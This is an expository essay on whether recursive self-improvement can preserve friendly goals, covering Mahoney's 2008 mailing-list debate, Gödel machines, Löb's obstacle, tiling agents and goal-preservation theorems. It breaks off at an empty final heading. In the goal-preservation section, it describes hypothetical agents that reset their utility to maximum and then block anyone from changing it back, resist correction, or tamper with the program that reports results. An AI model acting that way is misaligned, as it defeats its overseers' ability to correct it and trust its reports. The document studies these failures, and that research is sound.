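# Can recursive self-improvement produce friendly AI without a formal model, or only faster competition among AIs?

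## The question and the 2008 argument behind it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the result is better at making further improvements. A program that learns to play stronger chess does not qualify, because it has not become better at improving programs. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, says that an agent that only improves itself makes linear gains, while one that improves its own ability to improve gains more from each step than from the step before. People dispute this prediction of growing gains, but it explains why the subject attracts so much attention.

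The idea of RSI predates the term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. "Intelligence explosion" now covers any rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that RSI drives. In *New report*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky restates the thesis without requiring that the first machine already surpass everyone. In his account, a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one still, and the process continues far past human intelligence.

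Good had company. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would start a "rapid evolutionary process". John von Neumann, in a text that appeared the same year, described a critical size for machines that build machines. Below it each generation comes out poorer than the last, and above it each machine can build others more capable than itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collects these passages and then separates three things that the word "self-improving" can cover:

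- **Self-modification** changes a program without making it better, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection.
- **Self-improvement** makes the program better at its task, usually by tuning it, but seldom yields a fundamentally more capable algorithm. The gains soon shrink.
- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the program better at getting better, and could replace its whole algorithm several times over.

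Working on its own code is therefore not enough to make a program recursively self-improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising program run on itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the next 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. Buying more memory does not count either, though designing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working RSI software. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) had already described half a century of consistent failure to build a system that learns and improves without limit, and reported that critics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

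A friendly AI is one whose goals are good for humans and stay so as it improves itself. Someone has to give the AI good goals at the start. Each successor, meaning the changed version or new system that an AI produces, must then pursue the same goals as the system that made it, a property called goal preservation. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early treatment of the subject, has a section on the goal systems of a "seed AI", an AI that people design to begin RSI. The worry behind all such work is that an intelligence explosion could be fast, in which case its builders would have to settle the goals beforehand and would need some reason to expect them to last.

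### Mahoney's request for a model

On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, asked SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman AI, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He meant a simulated environment in which agents improve their own intelligence or some other suitable measure (Mahoney, 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*). He excluded genetic algorithms because their agents change at random and an outside fitness function, which the agents did not choose, determines which ones survive. He also excluded simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, because he required them to work that out for themselves.

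The exclusions depend on the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, here called the gate. Five days later Mahoney stated the requirement more exactly, saying that the parent alone must have the authority to judge the fitness of its children, although he conceded that events beyond the parent's control might kill a child anyway. This requirement separates the two categories the argument depends on. In evolutionary self-improvement, something produces variants and keeps those that pass a test, or survive in an environment, that the improver did not choose. In non-evolutionary self-improvement, the improver works out what to change and judges whether its successor is better.

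Mahoney listed considerations on both sides. In favour of RSI he mentioned Moore's law, the ease of upgrading hardware, the (arguably irrelevant) fact that people improve themselves by studying, and a calculation about the brain. Evolution, on his figures, produced brains that can learn 10^9 bits of knowledge from only 10^7 bits of genetic information, so a brain can hold a hundred times more than its own genetic blueprint, and nothing in principle stops people from understanding their own code. Against RSI he set four arguments:

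- A Turing machine (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.
- Nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.
- As far as he knew, nobody had a non-evolutionary model of RSI in humans, animals, machines or software.

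Mahoney argued that if RSI is possible, simple agents far below human intelligence should be able to do it in a simple simulated world. If nobody can show this, he asked, why believe that humanity is close to achieving it? He did not claim to have shown that RSI is impossible.

Stuart Armstrong, another member of the list, offered what he called a crude and simplistic model, in which agents start out artificially crippled and improve by removing the handicap. He claimed to have non-evolutionary RSI "for dumb models" and some approximate ways of measuring intelligence above the human level, but admitted there was a big gap between the two. Mahoney rejected the model because Armstrong had not shown that the crippled agents could tell for themselves whether their offspring had lost the handicap, as the model requires. He added that even if they could, they would improve only to the level of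 the original, uncrippled agents. The second objection is more damaging, because restoring an ability that was deliberately removed reveals little about how to acquire a new one.

### Does a machine's complexity limit its successors?

The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Mahoney's first argument was that this quantity cannot rise from parent to child. Peter de Blanc answered on 22 June with a counterexample, a machine that stores a model number in its memory and outputs a copy of itself with that number increased by one. This produces an endless line of descendants, no two of them alike. If the first machine has a complexity of K bits, some descendant must exceed K, because only finitely many machines have a complexity of K bits or less. The parent of the first descendant to exceed K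 has a complexity of K or less, so it has output a machine more complex than itself.

The increase is real and very small. To describe machine n it is enough to describe machine 1 and then state n, and a number n takes about log₂ n bits to write down:

complexity of machine n ≤ K + log₂ n + a small overhead

The thousandth copy therefore adds about 10 bits, the millionth about 20 and the billionth about 30. If machine 1 needs a million bits to describe, a million generations of copying raise its complexity by roughly 0.002%. The rise is not steady, because a round number such as 2^1000 has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so the copy with that number may be simpler than its parent.

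McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed that de Blanc was right but thought it hardly mattered. A theorem limits the complexity of any program's output to the complexity of the program, plus that of its input, plus a small constant, and de Blanc's machine stays within this limit. Mahoney's premise is therefore false as worded but nearly true once the constant is added. McCabe objected that complexity is the wrong measure. A billion PCs have about the same algorithmic complexity as one, but nobody would call them about equally useful. Conversely, the millionth of de Blanc's copies is more complex than the first but no better at anything. McCabe added that any real-world device takes in so much complex input that the theorem would never limit it in practice.

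Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* identifies the step where the complexity argument fails. A solver of a given complexity can settle whether programs halt only up to a certain size, but adding complexity to the solver doesn't necessarily let it settle more of them, since anyone can raise a program's complexity by feeding it random bits. His example is a short program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner of their tournament. By the strict definition of complexity, the winner is no more complex than the program, however capable the winner has become.

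The argument came back years later on Twitter, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives much the same reply, that a successor of equal or lower complexity need not be worse. The clearest example comes from a commenter there, who discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has nearly the same source code after one practice game as after 10^20, and so nearly the same complexity, but only the version with more practice plays Go well today. Algorithmic complexity ignores running time, which is much of what an improver would want to improve. The same commenter grants that the argument is partly right. If somebody tosses a coin out of sight, no successor, however clever, can deduce how it landed, because that information has to come from the world. This is a problem for an AI in a sealed box, which is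 the case that Mahoney's rule about outside information covers, but hardly at all for one that can read and experiment.

### Can an agent tell that its successor is smarter?

Mahoney claims that an agent able to produce or test a better agent would already be that good, but producing and testing are separate abilities. Yudkowsky's essay dismisses the claim about producing, and seems right to, because the same reasoning implies that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The claim about testing is harder to dismiss, and most of Mahoney's long message of 20 June is about it.

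List members had suggested that an AI could prove itself more than human by winning an election or making a hit film. Mahoney replied that voters and cinema audiences judge those tests, and that a large group is collectively more intelligent than any one person. Such tests could not measure an intelligence greater than all of humanity's. He then tried to build a better test from tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes, finding a proof that a machine can verify, or winning at chess.

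In the chess version, an agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play, and by agreement the loser dies. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. Mahoney saw two flaws. A random change might produce a child that breaks the agreement, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Chess is also finite, so no further improvement is possible once the agents have worked out perfect play. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, also considers pitting an AI against its own copy and raises a larger form of the cheating worry, that sufficiently powerful copies might carry the fight into the outside world. He also reports that such testing is slow, since confirming that a new chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games, with a result such as 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even that is optimistic because,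 leaving draws aside, two equal players would produce a lead at least that large for the newer program about one time in six. Reaching the usual statistical standard would take some 40,000 games.

The chess proposal uses random variation and the death of the loser, as any evolutionary process does. It was a candidate for recursive self-improvement only because the agents themselves chose the test. On Mahoney's definition, then, whether a process is evolutionary depends on who chooses the test, not on whether chance is involved.

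A test that grows with the players, such as factoring ever larger numbers, would avoid the ceiling. Mahoney thought it had a deeper problem, because nobody has proved that such tasks are hard. People believe factoring is hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. A proof would not be enough either, because a problem can be hard in general and trivial in many instances. One of his examples was deciding whether some members of a set of integers add up to zero. For the integers from 1 to n, the answer is plainly no, and adding −1 to the set makes it plainly yes. He concluded that choosing the hard instances takes as much intelligence as solving them.

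In Mahoney's last attempt, the agents made up their own problems, and parent and modified child again played to the death. The winner would be slightly more intelligent than the loser on average. But a randomly altered child is on average less intelligent than its parent, and he believed the contest would select for intelligence too weakly to make up the loss. This is another form of von Neumann's threshold, with the process stuck on the side where it degenerates. Mahoney offered no proof of this flaw, but he suggested that the model might be simple enough to test in software.

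The demand for proven hardness looks too strong. In 2009 a list member named Luke objected that a tester can set a problem beyond its own powers by giving the AI a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher that rests on the difficulty of factoring, and asking for the private key. Mahoney (2009), in *to-do list for strong, nice AI*, asked how the tester would know whether the AI was right if it replied that the job would take 10^100 years because no faster method exists. The tester would not know, but if the AI returns the key, anyone can check it in moments. Such a test can therefore confirm that an improvement has happened, though not that none was available, and a gate needs only the former. But skill at factoring is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality that is really wanted, and a successor could gain on it while losing elsewhere.

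### The definition comes apart

On 14 September 2008 Mahoney told the list that he had written a recursively self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", and drafted a paper with a rigorous definition. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program that rewrites itself is an illusion. A computer stores programs and data in the same memory, so a program that overwrites some of its own code gains at most the use of those extra memory cells. He gave the example of a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Someone watching the wrong part of the memory could mistake its list of pending moves for a program that keeps changing.

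On 16 September Mahoney conceded that, under the definitions in his draft, RSI was no different from an ordinary program with a goal that would do better with more time to run. He turned to examples instead. Self-improvement might include knowledge about how to accumulate knowledge, books on how to write books, software tools for writing software, computers that help to design faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger brains. He excluded machine learning, education, evolution, culture and economic growth. His criterion was that RSI uses no information that was unavailable at the start, and that the agents making the improvement know the goal and can test themselves or their offspring against it. The examples fit this criterion badly, since people who write software tools learn from outside all the time. He ended by asking how to express the idea formally as a property of Turing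 machines. In October Denis offered a rough answer, a three-step general problem solver that would find better ways of carrying out its own steps, but conceded that it was too general to run.

Three months after he asked for a model, Mahoney had a program that met his definition, but he had lost faith in the definition. This affects how much we can conclude from the absence of a model, since it was at least partly due to a lack of agreement on what would count as one.

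His plainest words on competition are in the same message of 16 September. He wrote that in the cases he excluded, the agents and the system they belong to have different goals. The "goal" of evolution (the quotation marks are his) is greater fitness in competition, which conflicts with the creatures' own goals of food, sex and staying alive. He made a parallel point about an economy and the people in it who want money. He did not predict in the message that self-improving AIs will fight over resources.

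### The argument in four steps

The full argument that grows out of Mahoney's question can be set down as follows.

1. Nobody has a non-evolutionary model of RSI.
2. So AI systems will improve by variation and selection.
3. Selection keeps the AIs that gain the most resources.
4. So nobody can fix the values of a self-improving AI in advance.

Mahoney himself accepted the first two steps, though he argued for the second differently. He argued that an agent cannot predict a system of greater algorithmic complexity than its own, so RSI has to proceed by experiment. Some copies will do worse than others, so he concluded that the process is an evolutionary algorithm. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known case for the claim about selection. Two expressions in the argument each have more than one meaning.

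"Formal model" can mean a model of how an agent justifies changes to itself. Mahoney wanted this kind, in which agents decide, on grounds they can state, that a successor is better. The term can also mean a model of how fast capability grows. In *simplistic models of capability growth*, posted to the same mailing list, Hines (2009) models capability as rising by a constant amount for each unit of effort, so steady effort gives straight-line growth. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is a much more elaborate attempt, and METR describes its parameter estimates as very loose and a first draft. Finally, the term can mean a model of how rival systems interact. The claim about resources needs this third kind, since a growth equation would not support it, or show whether a successor keeps its goals.

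"Evolutionary" can mean selection among variants by a test the variants did not choose, which is Mahoney's sense, or it can simply mean gradual. Turchin means gradual when he distinguishes evolutionary from revolutionary self-improvement and predicts that an AI will prefer the evolutionary style. An AI that made small changes it understood and checked itself would fit his prediction without being evolutionary in Mahoney's sense. Minsky's "rapid evolutionary process" is ambiguous, but he wrote of a machine that improves both itself and its model of itself, which sounds closer to deliberate redesign than to selection among random variants.

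The step from the missing model to variation and selection is weak, because the lack of a model does not show that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is impossible. Seven years after the exchange, Yampolskiy still listed the field's fundamental open question as whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. The premise was also doubtful when Mahoney wrote, because Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change useful. A later paper, *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018), formally defines one class of RSI systems, proves that computable and efficient ones exist in a restricted version, and reports simulations in which the running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities to search. These restricted results leave open whether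 RSI can work for a general intelligence, but they weaken the premise from "no model exists" to "no practical and general model exists", which gives Mahoney's conclusion less support.

Self-improvement can also fall anywhere between blind variation and perfect self-knowledge. An engineer, human or artificial, can have good reasons for a change and still need to test it. Yampolskiy uses the term "indirect RSI" for people and AI programs working together to build better AI programs. In 2015 he thought a limited version was already under way, though he noted that the people involved were not themselves improving.

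The claim about resources depends on who does the selecting. Selection pressure is the tendency of some heritable traits to spread because their bearers are copied or kept more often. If AIs persist and multiply by what they can acquire, acquisitive traits will spread. If a company decides which version to keep, the traits that spread will be those that please the company or score well on its tests, a danger closer to the proxy-score problem than to a struggle for survival. *The Selfish Machine* considers intelligent aliens, who almost certainly arose by natural selection. It calls it plausible that they would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Applying this inference to AI requires first showing that the same kind of selection shaped it. A singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective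 rivals, would avoid competition between AIs, although its goals could still change from one version to the next.

A non-evolutionary model would not by itself produce Friendly AI. An agent that judges each successor by its own goals will tend to preserve those goals, whether they are good or bad. Mahoney's reasons for doubting that anyone could build a Friendly AI, which he gave in October 2009, did not involve selection. He wrote that friendliness means roughly doing what people want, with conflicts settled as an ideal market without secrets would settle them. He estimated that writing out this definition in full would take about 10^17 bits, because there are about 10^10 people and each knows about 10^7 bits that nobody else knows. He acknowledged that his one-sentence version was "cheating", since it points to human brains without describing what they contain, and that it left "people"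 undefined. Luke replied that programmers often need only an object's interface and can leave its contents to someone else. If an AI can consult people, a pointer may be enough, and most of the objection based on the 10^17-bit estimate no longer applies. Mahoney's other objection, which does not depend on the estimate, was that a test for friendliness is only as reliable as the tester, and he asked how anyone would know that the tester was not lying.

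## Proof-based models of a program that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber (2003) described the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines*, almost five years before Mahoney asked for a model. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, given a proof that the change is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

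### How a Gödel machine works

The machine runs on an ordinary computer whose memory changes step by step. Its starting software has two parts that share the computer's time. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs that a change to the software would be beneficial. A rewrite can replace either part or both.

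A utility function defines what counts as paying. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last moment of the machine's life, and E is an average over the ways the environment might respond. Other goals also work if someone can state them formally. Searching for proofs takes time the machine could use to earn reward, so the function already accounts for that loss.

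To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms that describe itself and its surroundings. Schmidhuber gives it six groups:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might tell the machine that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and action, and the value of each rewarding or punishing input.
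- Environment axioms contain whatever the designer assumes about the world, for instance that it follows some unknown member of a given set of probability distributions.
- A fourth group holds the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
- Initial state axioms describe the machine's memory at the start, including all of its software.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

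The axioms can describe the software that contains them, despite the apparent circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. This avoids going through all possible proofs in order of length, which would take time exponential in the length of the proof. A proof technique has instructions that add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line to save space. Another instruction reads a piece of memory and enters what it finds as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn what it outputs. Another stores a candidate for the new software. These instructions can't put a false step into a proof, so nobody has to check the proof afterwards.

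The last instruction looks at the final line of the proof and tests whether it is the target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep the present software at time t₁)

If it is, and t₁ has not passed, the machine waits until t₁ and then hands control to the candidate. The machine has no other way to change its software.

If the machine keeps its present software, it continues searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of any better candidate it might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, but the optimality is relative to the machine's axioms and initial searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms were contradictory, the machine could prove the target theorem for any candidate and install it.

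The strict inequality can also keep the machine from ever making a change. Yampolskiy lists a "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improving software, in which a system never makes a change because making it later always looks just as good. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version of the theorem that replaces > with ≥, so the machine switches once it has proved that switching is no worse than not switching.

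### Mahoney's conditions and the cost of proof

The Gödel machine meets Mahoney's central condition, since the parent alone judges the child, using a goal it has had from the start. The design also weakens his claim that an agent able to test a better agent would already be that good. To prove the target theorem, the machine only has to show which version will do better, without calculating how well either will do, and that can be easy. If a change makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast and takes negligible time to install, the machine can prove that the change is an improvement without knowing what the faster searcher will find.

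Schmidhuber's machine fits Mahoney's conditions on outside information less closely. It receives inputs from its environment, which violates Mahoney's later rule against information that was unavailable at the start. But these inputs are not instructions on how to improve, which is what his first rule excluded. Some of Schmidhuber's examples have no later inputs, so they satisfy even the stricter rule. In one, the machine has to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and earns a reward of 1/t if it takes time t. Mahoney also wanted to see simple agents improve themselves in a simulated world, but Schmidhuber had only a design and theorems.

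Nobody has turned the design into a practical system, mainly because the search takes too long. The searcher gives longer proof techniques a smaller share of its time. If the useful technique is 30 instructions long and the language has 50 instructions, that technique's share is about one part in 10^51, so finding it takes roughly 10^51 times as long as running it. The search still has what computer scientists call an optimal order of complexity, because this factor stays the same however hard the problem gets. A Gödel machine could in principle find a proof that lets it replace its slow searcher, but it would have to use that searcher to find the proof. Schmidhuber closes by asking which theorems a builder should supply as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them.

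The machine also makes no change unless it can prove the change will help, and Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments in which it never proves anything useful. He replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This reply seems too quick, because engineers often adopt changes based on tests, without proof that the changes will help.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a further objection, to the axioms about the world. An agent must assume some prior distribution over environments before it can prove anything about its own environment, and the choice of prior is arbitrary. The agent's proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection does not apply to proofs in pure mathematics or, for the most part, to proofs about the machine's own code. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors, so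 a realistic machine could prove only that statements hold with some probability.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews recent self-improving systems and finds that their designers have given up proof for statistical estimates or scores on outside benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after the Gödel machine but uses testing instead of proof.

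### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Faster computers would speed up the search, but they would not remove a logical obstacle. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites will not be destructive because the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful for all those that follow. But the machine may be unable to prove this if its successor will act on proofs of its own.

Write T for a formal system, such as arithmetic with some axioms about the machine added. T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P, and □P is the statement, written inside T, that T proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

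if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. A consistent system can therefore accept this conditional only for statements it can prove, although one would expect a sensible reasoner to accept it for every P, since that amounts to trusting one's own proofs.

The proof uses three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves A, then T proves □A. From □(A → B) and □A, T can derive □B. From □A, T can derive □□A. The proof also needs a self-referring sentence Q that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves Q, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P.

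1. From □Q, T derives □(□Q → P), because Q is equivalent to □Q → P.
2. From □Q, T also derives □□Q. Together with the previous line this gives □P.
3. By the supposition, □P gives P. So T has proved □Q → P.
4. But □Q → P is equivalent to Q. So T has proved Q, and therefore also □Q.
5. From □Q and □Q → P, T proves P.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action serves its goal, and it is considering building a more capable successor that uses the same system and rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could work them all out, it would have little need for the successor. It needs a general assurance that whenever T proves an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this for every action can also prove that every action serves the goal, including disastrous ones. Similarly, an agent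 that trusts T without restriction can prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and hence 0 = 1.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) restates it for a machine deciding whether to edit its source code, and notes that such a machine can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

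Despite the obstacle, a Gödel machine can still justify some rewrites. For example, it can prove that a faster routine gives the same answers as a slower one without assuming that everything its successor proves is true. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. The obstacle prevents the machine from giving blanket approval to whatever a successor may later prove, and such approval would be desirable before the machine replaces itself with a much better reasoner.

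A parent can avoid the problem by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Each successor also loses an axiom and every theorem that depended on it, although self-improvement is supposed to make the agents more capable. Starting with a stronger system only delays the last generation. Even an agent whose system has such an axiom for every Tₙ must pick a particular n for its successor, so the sequence still ends after finitely many generations.

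### Partial remedies

The search for a solution is called tiling. *Tiling Agents*, a forum reference page, describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for help with the research, gives a more exact condition, under which a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, any self-modification is guaranteed to preserve them.

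Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that stop the loss of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that each describes an infinite line of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of power chosen at the start. But these agents do not maximise utility, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes; they act when they can prove that a condition holds. The constructions do not cover choices between uncertain prospects, which are most of the choices an agent faces in the real world.

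Another repair is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. In the usual logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, so □P → P holds for every P, and by Löb's theorem every P is then provable. The usual logic of belief requires only that no agent believes a contradiction. This is □P → P where P is a contradiction, so Löb's theorem makes that contradiction provable. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this result. They let an agent reason consistently about its own knowledge, but proving that it would keep its goals while rebuilding itself requires a further argument.

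Any such argument must also account for the parent's inability to predict what a more intelligent successor will do. A chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning of this kind, in which an agent relies on general properties of its successor because it cannot foresee the successor's choices. It is a requirement that a theory of self-improvement should satisfy, but it does not supply the theory.

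Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to satisfy this requirement with probabilities instead of proofs, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. An agent can seem rational and still not trust its later self. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and standard decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay.

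Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, tells the agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which removes its reason to rewrite itself. In the simplest version, the agent makes one calculation to choose a policy, which specifies its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if utility depends only on outward behaviour, because for every such policy there is another that behaves identically without self-modification and so has the same utility.

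Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision, and no powerful agent could work that way. In the more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time, so it has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too. To prove that this agent won't rewrite itself, they first have to assume that it never settles for the worse option in this way, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try narrower assumptions, and describe all of their results as sketches.

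Another gap is that an agent reasoning about its successor's calculations is uncertain about mathematics itself, while ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, addresses this by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor treats these probabilities as market prices, which must be good enough that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits. It comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later consider a statement likely, it considers the statement likely now. This is close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof system. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the known algorithm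 is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern the inductor's beliefs, whereas a theory of tiling has to cover an agent's actions, including which successor it builds.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Even if an agent could foresee the effects of any change to itself, with no obstacle from Löb's theorem, it might not keep its goals. Steve Omohundro argued in an influential 2008 paper that it would, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it fails for some agents.

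In this model, an agent repeatedly acts on the world and receives an observation. Its utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With each action, the agent may also choose its utility function for the next step. The agent's choices therefore depend on how it evaluates its future.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
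|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Promotes it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent maximizes its own expected value by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its expected total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The designer wants good moves, but a bug lets the agent type a command that resets its utility function to 1. After that, the agent only has to prevent anyone from changing it back.

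The ignorant agent does not consider that changing itself will change what it does later. It rates two actions equally if they have the same immediate effect on the world, even if one of them ruins its software, so it may pick either.

The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal by its original goal. Switching to a policy that would act worse by that goal, after even one observation that might occur, would lower expected value, so the agent won't switch to it. Its next policy is therefore also optimal by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result that covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The realistic agent may still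 change itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute the same actions faster.

The theorem covers changes to an agent's goal, but not to the evidence the agent uses to judge whether it has met that goal. A realistic chess agent, for example, would not reset its utility function, but it might tamper with the program that reports who won. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and always chooses the best action.

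*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek et al., 2020) tests that last assumption by weakening the agent's rationality in four ways. The harm from self-modification does not grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong discount factor, but it can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes chooses an action a little worse than the best.

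Discounting lets a small error grow. If γ = 0.9, the best possible future is worth 10 to an agent today, and everything after the 66th step is worth less than 0.01. An agent that settles for anything within 0.01 of the best could therefore accept a change that makes all of its behaviour after that step worthless. Every real system makes errors this small, so the 2016 theorem gives little assurance about any AI that someone might build.

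### Programs that generate programs

The models so far describe a single agent that considers its next change. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wenyi Wang asks how quickly a sequence of changes might reach the best available program. Wang represents each program only by its probabilities of generating the other programs in a finite set. The system runs its current program, which generates another, and switches to the new program if it has a better score.

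The score is the expected number of steps until the system reaches the best program. Wang gives an example with four programs. Program 1 is the best and scores 0. Program 2 generates program 1 three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 generates each of the four with equal probability and reaches program 1 in 8/3 steps on average, sometimes through program 2. Program 4 can reach program 1 only through program 2 and needs about 3.06 steps. A program with a low score is therefore good at leading to better programs, which makes the improvement recursive.

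Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 (just over a million) programs. The first program guessed uniformly, and each of the others could generate only a small random subset. These simulations produced the logarithmic running time, whereas guessing alone would need about a million tries for the largest set. All 100 runs on a set of that size reached the best program.

The speed depends on knowing the scores beforehand, and Wang points out that computing them takes longer than trying every program in turn. The model also fails Mahoney's test. Its programs generate candidates at random, and the experimenter's scores determine which survive, so the process is evolutionary in Mahoney's sense. The model shows how fast self-improvement could go if a program could select candidates perfectly, but it doesn't explain how a program could do that.

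### An introspection threshold

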